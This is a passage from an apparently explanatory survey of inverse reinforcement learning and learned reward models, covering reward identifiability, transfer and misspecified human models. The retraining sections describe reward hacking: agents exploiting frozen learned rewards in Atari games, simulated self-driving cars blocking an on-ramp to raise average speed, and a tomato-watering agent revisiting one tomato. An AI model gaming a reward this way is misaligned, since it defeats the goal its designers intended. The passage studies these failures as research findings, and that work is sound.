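The most direct remedy is to watch the same expert in a changed environment. After the corridors are swapped, an expert who wants to be in X goes through the right-hand door 80% of the time, while one who likes the left-hand door chooses it as often as before. A second batch of demonstrations therefore distinguishes A from B. Comparing imagined runs with the rooms swapped answers the same question without anyone having to rebuild the corridors.

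In general, each environment hides its own set of changes to the reward, and only a change that both environments hide can survive. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit Rolland and colleagues (2022) with the exact condition for two noisy experts who share a reward and whose policies the learner knows perfectly. Write E − γP for the matrix that turns any potential into the change in reward that it hides under dynamics P. This matrix has a row for every combination of state and action and a column for every state. Placing the matrices for the two environments side by side gives twice as many columns, and the condition is

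rank [E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2 × (number of states) − 1

With 20 states and 5 actions, the table has 100 rows, 40 columns and a rank of 39. The rank is one less than the number of columns because no environment of this kind can reveal the constant in the reward. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, a recovered reward transfers exactly to a broad range of dynamics if and only if it is determined up to a constant.

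The condition assumes that the same R(s, a) applies in both environments, which isn't always true. For example, the van driver gets 4 for arriving on time and nothing for arriving late, so the motorway is worth 2 when half of all trips are late and 3.6 when only one in ten is. A learner that assigns the reward to the choice of road would infer that the driver's preferences had changed.

A more practical objection is that nobody knows an expert's policy perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how much damage a small error can do. In their example, the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and the learner has recovered its exact opposite. The first environment is the one where actions have no consequences. The second is the same except that one action in state 0 slightly changes the odds, by an amount β. The two environments satisfy the rank condition for any β above zero. Yet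 the first expert's behaviour is exactly optimal for the reversed reward, and the second's falls short only by an amount proportional to β. When β is small, no realistic number of demonstrations would reveal the mistake. In a third environment, a policy trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.81, where spending every step in state 1 earns 10.

The rank condition tests only whether the two environments differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with a measure of how much they differ, based on the angles between the two sets of hidden changes. If the smallest relevant angle is close to zero, some change to the reward is nearly invisible in both environments, and a small error in the estimated behaviour can become a large error in the reward. If that angle is large enough, a reward for which both experts are nearly optimal will transfer to any dynamics with a bounded loss. Schlaginhaufen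 and Kamgarpour also give an algorithm that finds such a reward from a finite number of demonstrations, and they confirm the theory on a small grid.

### Transferring to a known target

Sometimes the learner has only one source of demonstrations but knows where it will use the reward. A hospital, for example, might collect demonstrations in a controlled setting and want a policy for its ordinary wards. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. The obvious approach is to estimate the reward in the source environment and then use it to solve the forward problem in the target, but any error in the estimated reward carries over into the solution.

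Hao and colleagues' alternative solves the equations for both environments together. It estimates the value of each action in the target environment, including the bonus for varied behaviour, and uses the source reward only to help find that value. They prove that this removes the first-order effect of errors in solving the source equations. Roughly, halving a small error halves its effect in the two-stage approach and cuts it to a quarter in the joint one. They also bound the loss of the resulting policy, and results from a sepsis treatment simulator supported the comparison between the two approaches.

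According to Villin and colleagues, the guarantee requires the source data to cover the situations the agent will meet in the target. Solving the equations jointly can't add information that the demonstrations lack, so it won't separate A from B.

### Hedging between the rewards that fit

A learner without a second environment can look for a reward that works reasonably well whichever explanation is true. In the two-room building, it could average A and B. The average gives a reward of 0.69 for being in X and 0.69 for using the left-hand door. It fits the demonstrations because it still predicts that the expert goes to X 80% of the time in the old building. After the swap, each door leads to a total reward of 0.69, so the agent chooses each door half the time.

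| Reward used after the swap | Earned if A is true | Earned if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.11 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| Average of A and B | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Averaging removes the worst case here without raising the expected reward. Lazzati and Metelli develop this kind of approach in two papers, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2026). A centroid is the average of a set, here a set of rewards. According to Villin and colleagues, the methods in both papers select rewards that are robust to the ambiguity that remains without the usual assumption that the expert is noisy.

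How well a hedge works depends on which rewards it covers. If the learner also includes, with equal weight, the possibility that the expert hates room X and loves the left-hand door, the average reward is 2.59 for the left-hand door and −1.20 for being in X. After the swap, an agent with this reward reaches X in about 2% of its runs, and earns 0.03 if A is true. Hedging therefore still requires choosing which explanations to include and how to weight them, just as Bayesian IRL requires choosing a prior.

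### Choosing where the expert should demonstrate

If the learner can change the environment, it's better to remove the ambiguity about the reward than to hedge against it. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose, from a fixed list of environments, where the expert should demonstrate next. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's mass or friction, and a driving simulator can change the road conditions, but every demonstration takes a skilled person's time.

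The method needs to know how much each environment could reveal. Villin and colleagues measure this by how strongly the expert's best policy there would respond to a small change in the reward. If the policy wouldn't respond at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment can detect the change. The algorithm then has two phases:

1. Visit each environment in turn until the estimate of the reward is good enough to guide the choice.
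2. In each later round, choose the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, collect demonstrations there and fit the reward again.

In the theory, the loss in a new environment has two parts. The first is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors, so doubling the demonstrations roughly halves it. Adding environments to the list makes the first phase longer but doesn't slow this rate. The second part is a bias due to what no environment on the list can reveal. If the left-hand door leads to X in every available building, no number of demonstrations will separate A from B. This bias is zero for environments on the list, and only a better list can reduce it for others.

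In their main experiment, each environment had 20 states, 5 actions and randomly generated dynamics. The learner had ten environments and 100 demonstrations. The researchers then computed the loss in 1,000 environments the learner had never seen and recorded the worst. They did this for two kinds of list. In the uniform kind, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two environments. In the mixed kind, some pairs were much more alike than others. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 repetitions.

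| Method | Environments with demonstrations | Uniform list | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice without the first phase | chosen | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with both phases | chosen | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | chosen | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | one | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | one | 26.62 | 96.06 |
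| Behavioural cloning | one | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME, which imitates experts from several environments with one policy | several | 4.91 | 24.47 |

IRL from a single environment did worse than behavioural cloning, by 18.2 to 15.1 on the uniform list and 24.4 to 20.0 on the mixed one. This contradicts the usual argument for IRL, that the reward remains useful after a change that makes the policy useless. IRL probably did worse because a cloned policy repeats the behaviour it learned, whereas an agent with a partly wrong reward works out a new way to maximise that reward in the new environment, and so acts on the reward's errors as well as its correct parts. When all the environments on the list revealed the same things about the reward, the methods, including imitation, performed about equally well.

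GAIL had the largest loss on both lists. For each test environment, the researchers trained a new policy on GAIL's score, although that score isn't a reusable reward.

Variety in the demonstrations helped policies as well as rewards. On the uniform list, RIME's single policy lost 4.9, far less than IRL from one environment, so most of the improvement there came from having demonstrations from several environments. On the mixed list, even IRL with demonstrations from all ten environments lost 19.6, barely less than a policy cloned from one environment. Only the methods that chose their environments had a clear advantage over cloning, and their worst loss was still more than four times as high as on the uniform list.

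The active method also worked with fewer demonstrations. In a second experiment, the learner could choose among 100 small mazes with random walls, in which the expert earned rewards for reaching one of three goals and waiting there. Active choice without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. The active learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked all three goals. These mazes were informative even though the expert couldn't do the task, because it wandered at random, which showed that it didn't prefer any of the other squares.

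In both experiments, the version without the first phase did best, although the proofs require that phase. Villin and colleagues accept that their theory is too cautious here.

The method's limits matter more for practical use. It works on a finite set of small environments in which the learner can list every state and compute the best policy exactly. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features. The simulated experts followed the assumed noise model, and the learner knew its temperature. The proofs extend to experts who deviate from that model, but the loss then includes an extra error proportional to the deviation. The learner must also solve the forward problem separately for each environment, which would take a lot of computation if there were many. Villin and colleagues suggest using a neural network to learn the features and applying their method only to its last layer, but they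 haven't tested this. Someone must also be able to change the environment while the expert is still available, which isn't possible with existing recordings.

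## Can a new agent be trained from scratch on a learned reward?

In the relearning test, the experimenter freezes the learned reward and trains a new policy on it from random initial weights in the same environment. If the reward describes the task, the new policy should do about as well as the old one.

The first policy's success doesn't guarantee that a new agent can learn the task from the frozen reward, because the first policy learned from a long series of rewards and the frozen one is only the last of them. When an early version overrated some behaviour, the policy drifted towards it, the behaviour appeared in the training data, and the next version rated it lower. These corrections cover only behaviour that the first policy tried.

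In the earlier building with a third room, Z, the expert never enters Z and the first policy stopped going there early in training. Suppose the final reward is right about the other rooms, with 1.39 for X and 0 for Y, but the network outputs 2 for Z. Because the first policy no longer opens the third door, the mistake does no harm, and no new data arrive to correct it. A new policy starts by trying each door a third of the time. It learns that Z has the highest reward and, with the usual noise in its choices, ends up there in 60% of its runs. If the reward were still in training, those visits would soon lower Z's score.

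Classical IRL methods largely avoid this problem because they train a policy from scratch on every candidate reward, so each round already tests whether a new agent can learn from that reward. Adversarial methods need less training because they improve a single policy a little at a time, but this means they don't run that test.

Someone who needs only a policy for the training environment can keep the first policy and discard the reward, as Finn and colleagues suggested for their pouring robot. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, reply that such a method learns a policy rather than a reward. It leaves no reward to reuse with a better training algorithm or a different network.

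### How far recovered rewards fall short

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) tested this on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The learner had 100 demonstrations from an expert trained for 50 million steps. With new policies trained on the final learned reward, the ant's true score was negative, and the other three robots stopped improving before they matched the expert. Sapora and colleagues suspect that those policies were stuck and more training wouldn't have helped.

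The baseline in *EvIL* was a version of GAIL. Once GAIL's policy matches the expert, its discriminator can barely tell the two apart, so it was never a promising source of reusable rewards. Other methods have done better. Policies retrained on rewards from f-IRL, which McKinney and colleagues mention, reportedly matched the expert. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, new policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward consistently reached the goal, even in a changed maze. The failure in *EvIL* is therefore common enough to worry about, but not inevitable.

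Sapora and colleagues propose three main changes to the training of the reward:

- The discriminator trains on everything the learner has ever done, not just its latest behaviour.
- Five discriminators, each paired with its own policy, replace the single one, and the reward is their average.
- From time to time, the algorithm resets the policy to random weights, less often as training goes on.

They measured how well the resulting rewards correlated with the true reward on states the learner visited. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relation, and 0 means none.

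| Training method | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Baseline with a larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Baseline with stored behaviour | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Baseline with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Full method without resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Full method | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The figures for one policy are noisy, with standard errors of around 0.1, but the pattern is the same in both columns. Resets help most, probably because each one makes a fresh policy learn from the reward, as the new agent will have to. The fresh policy makes the same kinds of early mistakes, so the discriminator can correct its scores for them before the reward is frozen. A larger network doesn't help, which suggests that the baseline was limited by data rather than capacity.

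With these changes, new policies did much better on the frozen reward, given enough training. The walker and the ant still needed a lot of it.

### A correct reward can still be slow to learn from

Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can make that policy much easier or harder to find. In the corridor with the charger, an agent without shaping has to reach the charger by chance before it learns anything, while the right potential rewards the first step towards it. The shaped and unshaped rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, so IRL may recover either one.

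Sapora and colleagues therefore search for a good potential separately, after learning the reward. They make 64 random variations of a potential, train a new policy with each, and measure how quickly its learned reward rises. They then shift the potential towards the variations that worked best. They do this 300 times, which makes 19,200 training runs, although for the hopper and the walker each run covers only the first fifth of normal training. They acknowledge that this is practical only with a simulator that takes little compute to run.

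The search improved retraining on every robot. The new hopper and humanoid agents matched or exceeded the expert, and the new ant agent scored thousands of points higher than it did with the baseline reward. The same potentials also helped when the researchers changed the robots' limb lengths or replaced 5% of their actions with random ones.

The value function that the expert learned in training is an obvious choice that takes less computation. It helped the ant but slowed down the other three robots. Sapora and colleagues think this is because the expert's value estimates are accurate only in states that a good policy visits, while a new policy needs guidance in bad states.

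### More practice for the first policy, a worse reward for the second

Preference reward models can fail the test too. McKinney and colleagues trained theirs on the half-cheetah with 2,000 comparisons of 50-step fragments. A simulated rater made the comparisons using the true reward and the Bradley–Terry model, so there was no human error. They varied only how long the first policy trained between batches of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million total steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

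With more practice, the first policy earned a higher true return, but the new policies earned a lower one. A developer who looked only at the first policy would have picked the setting that produced the worst learned reward. The likely cause is the mix of fragments being compared. After 8 million steps of practice, nearly all of them showed good running, while after 1 million they ranged from bad to good. An untrained policy starts by running badly, and the 8-million-step data gives the reward model few examples of bad running to learn from.

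This happened even though the true reward is almost a linear function of the robot's movements. It didn't happen in a 10-by-10 grid, where new policies did slightly better than the old ones however long the first policy practised. The learned reward still drifted away from the true one there, by a standard measure of distance between rewards, but this didn't change the new policies' behaviour.

The problem is easier to see in a larger grid, where an inside half and an outside half are joined by a gap two cells wide and the agent earns its reward by staying inside. The first policy mostly stayed inside, and the comparisons contained little information about the outside. A single reward network sometimes gave an outside cell a higher score than any inside cell. Some new policies did substantially better than the first, but almost as many did substantially worse, with a true return near zero.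 When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first.

Averaging works because the networks make different mistakes where they have no data. If their errors are independent, averaging five networks shrinks the typical error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. It wouldn't remove an error that all five share. The first policy performed about the same with one network as with five, so the ensemble's benefit would not have been visible from joint training.

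### Loopholes that only the new agent finds

Combining demonstrations with preferences might solve the problem if the cause is missing data. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested this combination on nine video games. The agent first imitated expert play. A reward model then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips, most of them made by a simulated rater with access to the game's score. In some versions, the researchers also added automatic comparisons that always ranked a clip of the expert above a clip of the early agent.

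They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it. In no game did the new agent do significantly better than agents trained alongside the reward, although it had a fully trained reward from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because it found ways to collect predicted reward that were unrelated to scoring. Its predicted reward rose while its true score collapsed.

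During joint training, the rater sees such tricks as soon as the agent uses them often, and marks them down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward was frozen. They recommend keeping a person in the loop, which prevents the problem but means the reward is never finished. Their reward models were also less accurate over short stretches of play than over long ones. An agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment, for example by repeating whatever triggers it.

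Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, report better results when they start from a reward that a person has written and use preferences to learn a correction to it. In a traffic simulator, the written reward was the average speed of all vehicles, which self-driving cars maximised by blocking the on-ramp so that nobody could merge. Simulated raters compared runs of the policy trained on the current reward with runs of a fixed reference policy, and the correction improved with each batch of comparisons.

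New policies trained on the repaired rewards were close to optimal in the traffic task, in a pandemic task where the agent set lockdown levels, and in a task where it gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. When training ran longer than it had during the repair, performance did not worsen in the traffic task, improved in the pandemic task, and eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

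Both the success and the failure fit how the repair worked. Each round retrained a policy from the same starting weights for a fixed number of steps, so the corrections covered only what a policy does within that many steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. That is sensible, but a description of the task shouldn't stop working after a certain amount of training. The test may also have been easy, because in these three tasks the policies used during the repair started from the reference policy's weights. If the new policies did too, they had a head start over a policy with random weights.

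The same study shows how a reward learned from preferences alone can go wrong on a simple grid where the agent waters tomatoes. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. After 1,800 comparisons, which always favored the run that visited more tomato squares, the model had learned to reward every visit, and the next policy stayed at a single tomato. Until an agent stayed in one place, the comparisons fit both rewards equally well.

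### The right behaviour for the wrong reason

Passing the relearning test doesn't show that a reward is correct. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward network on images of a grid in which an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block. They gave the network the true reward for every step of an expert's runs, which is more information than either demonstrations or preferences provide. The network learned to output 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 when one was. This matched the true reward on the expert's runs because the agent hides the goal block by standing on it.

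The researchers confirmed this with images that never occur in the task. The network output almost 1 when the goal was deleted, and almost 0 when there were two goals and the agent was on one of them. Yet new policies trained on this reward did nearly as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a version of the task with two goals. The outputs in that version were all wrong, but they were still higher when the agent was on a goal than when it was elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues point out that an object that removed all the goals would break the reward completely, because the agent would go straight to it.

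They found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network output a reward when the digits in the score display changed. Ibarz and colleagues had blacked out the score to prevent this. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the network tracked the ball instead. The table shows the true returns of policies trained on the true and learned rewards. All the learned rewards came from images with the score visible.

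| Game | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |

Hiding the score made the learned Seaquest reward much noisier, but a policy trained on it still earned 58% as much as one trained on the true reward. The Breakout policy earned only 35%, even though its reward network had learned a sensible feature and its outputs hardly changed when the score was hidden. Evidently, a learned reward can look reasonable and still train a policy poorly, or look noisy and train one better.

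### Do both kinds of reward fail for the same reason?

Recovered rewards and preference reward models mostly share the same problem when used to train a new agent from scratch. Both are learned from the behaviour of a policy that is improving, and a new policy starts with behaviour that the data may barely cover. Consistent with this, Michaud and colleagues found in Atari games that rewards learned from the exact reward at every step of expert play still produced policies far worse than those trained on the true reward. Averaging several networks and including more bad behaviour in the data work as remedies for both kinds of learned reward.

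A discriminator can lose earlier corrections unless the algorithm stores old behaviour, whereas a rater's comparison of two clips remains valid as training continues. But preferences convey little about the size of a difference in reward. Ibarz and colleagues note that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. Correcting a preference model also requires new judgements, while IRL can contrast a new agent's behaviour with the demonstrations it already has.

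None of these studies retrained agents on both kinds of reward for the same task. Sapora and colleagues saw their baseline fail on all four robots, and Ibarz and colleagues saw a large drop in three games out of nine, but the tasks, algorithms and amounts of data differ too much for those counts to show which kind is more fragile.

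## What happens when the demonstrator makes mistakes?

A learner can easily misread behaviour if it makes the wrong assumption about the demonstrator's mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still finishes late. The student underestimated the work, as people often do, but a learner that assumes good planning has to conclude that the student wanted this outcome. A learner that assumes a weakness for short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

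IRL interprets behaviour through an assumed model of the demonstrator, and if that model leaves out a mistake, the learner treats the mistake as a preference. In the two-room task, suppose the rooms look alike from inside and somebody swaps the corridors without telling the expert. The expert still wants to be in X and uses the left-hand door in 80% of its runs, but that door now leads to Y. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the expert knows the building, so it infers that Y is worth 1.386 more than X, and more runs would only increase its confidence in this error.

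### Any aim can explain any behaviour

A learner that assumes nothing about how rational the demonstrator is cannot rule out any reward by observing the demonstrator's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split the demonstrator into a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the demonstrator's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner can return π whatever reward it is given.

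The table gives three compatible pairs for the expert in the original two-room building.

| Planner | Value of X minus value of Y | Predicted share for X |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the better room | 1.386 | 80% |
| Usually picks the worse room | −1.386 | 80% |
| Ignores the reward and repeats the recorded behaviour | Anything, including 0 | 80% |

The planner in the second row reverses the sign of every reward before choosing, so it gives X a probability of exp(1.386) / (exp(1.386) + 1) = 80%. This reversal cancels the minus sign in the reward, and it would do so in any other building too. Swapping the corridors and telling the expert was therefore enough to distinguish reward A from reward B, but it can't distinguish these two pairs. The pairs also call for opposite kinds of help, since an assistant acting on the second row would try to keep the expert out of X.

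A natural response is that the second and third rows are contrived and that a learner should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Applying a planner to a reward takes one short instruction and produces the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
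2. A program that outputs the policy needs only a few more lines to output the pair in the third row, so that pair is about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
3. Reversing both signs also takes only a few lines, so the first two rows are about equally complex.
4. The pair that people would accept as correct also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. People's judgements about this vary between cultures, and one person may change their mind after hearing an argument. The policy doesn't contain these judgements, so the correct pair is probably more complex than the third row.

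The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The last is a conjecture, and the arguments for it are mostly qualitative. But the third step is enough to show that simplicity alone can't tell a learner whether people want something or want to avoid it. A machine that knows nothing about the reward risks a large loss. Whatever policy it follows, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward.

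Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone can't supply. People constantly judge each other's aims and often agree, so they presumably share such assumptions. The argument shows how much the inferred reward depends on these assumptions, but not that reasonable ones fail.

### Learning the biases

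Shah and colleagues look for assumptions that are weak enough to be true of real people. They first assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. That alone isn't sufficient, because someone who consistently pursued the worst outcome would satisfy it. So they also assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the learner knows the true reward in some of the tasks.

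If the rewards for some tasks are known, the learner can model the demonstrator's mistakes directly. It trains a neural network, the planner, to predict what the demonstrator does given each known reward. It then freezes the planner and searches for the rewards that best explain the behaviour in the remaining tasks. If no rewards are known, the learner first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

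The researchers tested both methods on 14-by-14 grids with 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator. One was optimal and five had a systematic bias, such as planning only a few steps ahead or underestimating the risk of slipping. The other six were noisy versions of these. The score is the true reward that an optimal agent earns by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The figures below are averages over each group of six.

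| Learner's model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with some known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% |
| Assumed optimal, neural-network planner | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed noisy, neural-network planner | 75% | 85% |
| Assumed optimal, exact planner | 96% | 48% |

When the learner started with neither known rewards nor an optimal planner, its average score dropped to about 3%, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Learning the biases avoided the large losses caused by assuming that a noisy demonstrator was optimal.

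For demonstrators without noise, however, the exact planner did best, although its assumption was wrong for five of the six. The neural network's approximations did more harm than the biases it was meant to correct. Shah and colleagues conclude that this harm far outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. That conclusion seems too pessimistic for noisy demonstrators, but they didn't test an exact planner that allows for noise, which might have beaten both learned planners. Their learner also used behaviour from 8,000 grids, far more than one person could demonstrate.

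People's mistakes also change as they practise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the demonstrator's policy stays fixed. It studies how to infer the reward of someone still learning the task, under weaker assumptions than noisy optimality.

### Which errors a model can tolerate

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how wrong a model can be before the reward is wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this question precise. Let f be the behavioural model that the learner assumes and g the rule that the demonstrator actually follows. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes g(R*) and looks for a reward R_h such that

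f(R_h) = g(R*)

The model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if every R_h that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R*. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. (The definition also requires that f would give an equivalent reward if it were correct, and that the demonstrator never does anything that f rules out.)

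| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly optimal | None | None |
| Noisy choice at each decision, as in Bayesian IRL | Any noise, if the best actions remain the most likely and every action is possible | Wrong temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong temperature, and some others that are hard to describe | Wrong temperature |
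| Any of these, with a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The model behind Bayesian IRL can therefore handle clumsy or careless experts if the learner needs only a good policy for the same environment, as long as the expert's most common action in each state is the best one. This condition fails when someone regularly gives in to a nearby temptation, because their most common action is then a mistake.

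Assuming the wrong discount factor, γ, is a more surprising problem, since researchers often choose this number somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose an expert is equally likely to take 1 unit of reward now or a prize ten steps later. If the expert's γ is 0.9, the prize must be worth 2.87 units, but a learner that assumes γ = 0.99 will infer a value of only 1.11.

With an assumed γ of 0.91, the inferred value would be 2.57, which is much closer. In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected small errors to have small effects like this, but their theorems covered only exact equivalence. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the error on their scale from 0 to 1. They proved that if the assumed discount factor or the assumed dynamics are even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to fall within any distance below 0.5 of the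 true one. The proofs use extreme rewards like the one for the optional stop, where large gains and losses cancel at only one discount factor. They acknowledge that a learner might avoid the problem by excluding such rewards, provided that it doesn't exclude the true one.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. In the two-room task, an expert who values X by 0.01 more than Y goes to X in 50.25% of its runs, and one with the opposite preference does so in 49.75%. Telling the two experts apart would take tens of thousands of runs. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the scale of the rewards, so it puts the two experts' rewards at the maximum distance of 1, even though confusing them would reduce the expert's reward by at most 0.01 per run. The theorem still holds if the overall size of the reward is fixed, because potential shaping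 can account for nearly all of that size without affecting behaviour.

The errors that noisy models do tolerate are those of a demonstrator who behaves exactly as the model predicts for some slightly different reward. Villin and colleagues assume an expert of this kind, whose behaviour in every environment fits the same nearby reward. They prove that the learned reward then transfers about as well as the expert itself performs, apart from the usual error due to limited data. This covers someone who is slightly confused about the goal, but not the driver who misjudges ice, unless one nearby reward explains that driver's behaviour on every road.

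### How large the errors are in practice

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also begins with a discouraging theorem. When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, it is possible to construct, for any set of demonstrations, a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction changes the probabilities of exactly the actions in the data. In the paper's example, for certain rewards, the demonstrator favours a tiny interval around the recorded action by a factor of a billion, an error real people are unlikely to make.

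Their more hopeful theorem requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something keeps rising, an action that has become less popular never becomes popular again. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × (divergence between the assumed and actual policies)

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Improving the model of the demonstrator therefore lowers the limit on the error in the reward.

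The guarantee can still be too loose to use. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, their bound is about 8.9. A model that picked among the four actions at random would never have a divergence above 1.4, so the experiments are more informative than the bound.

In the simpler experiments, an agent on a grid could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to reach a goal worth more, and the learner had to infer the goal's value. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, while others cared too little about the future. In every case, a small error in the learner's model of the demonstrator caused only a small error in the inferred reward.

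The researchers then collected flights from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Many of the players misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumes skilled flying would infer the wrong position for the pad. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate these flights and used it to represent the human demonstrator. They then moved the learner's model of the demonstrator step by step from near-optimal flying towards this policy. The error in the pad's inferred position fell as the model improved, and no small error in the model led to a very inaccurate reward.

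These results are encouraging, but each reward had only one unknown number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the pad. The theorem also assumes that one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object to this assumption, and to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. Their objections are strongest for a neural network that could represent almost any reward. If the form of the reward is known and there are only a few numbers to fit, the experiments are probably the better guide.

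### Mistakes that reveal the reward

Biased behaviour can be more informative about the reward than perfect behaviour. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated drivers who planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead while merging into traffic. There were four possible rewards, and the learner knew how far ahead the driver planned. The table shows the geometric average of the probability the learner gave to the true reward, along with two results from a second IRL method.

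| Planning horizon | Probability of the true reward | Similarity of inferred and true rewards (1 is perfect) | Normalised return from the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 steps | 44% | 0.940 | 0.98 |
| 7 steps | 25% | 0.350 | 0.86 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four rewards. The learner gained almost nothing from watching them, since it would have reached 25% without any data. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake, and this mistake revealed their preference. The last column shows again that good performance is weak evidence of a correct reward, since the reward learned from the seven-step drivers was not much like the true one but still earned a return of 0.86.

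Chan and colleagues found similar benefits in small random tasks, where demonstrators with seven of the eight types of bias they tried could be more informative than perfectly rational ones. But the learner has to know about the bias. When it treated biased demonstrators as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do better.

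All these demonstrators were simulated. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, but this would help only if they did so consistently.

### Mistakes in comparisons

People who compare behaviour make mistakes too, and preference learning also relies on a model of those mistakes. Skalse and Abate's definition applies to comparisons, where f is the Bradley–Terry model and g is how the judge actually chooses.

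Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors become rare when one option is much better, so the model doesn't fit a judge who sometimes presses the wrong button. Suppose a loss is worth 0, a safe result 1 and a win 3, and the judge compares the safe result and the win with the loss. Without slips, the judge would choose the safe result 73% of the time and the win 95% of the time. If the judge presses the wrong button in 10% of answers, these shares become 68% and 86%, and the inferred rewards are 0.78 and 1.83. The order is still correct, but the win has lost more value than the safe result. A gamble with a 40% chance of a win and a 60% chance of a loss is truly worth 1.2, more than the safe result. Under the inferred rewards it is worth 0.73, less than the safe result's 0.78, so an agent would wrongly refuse it.

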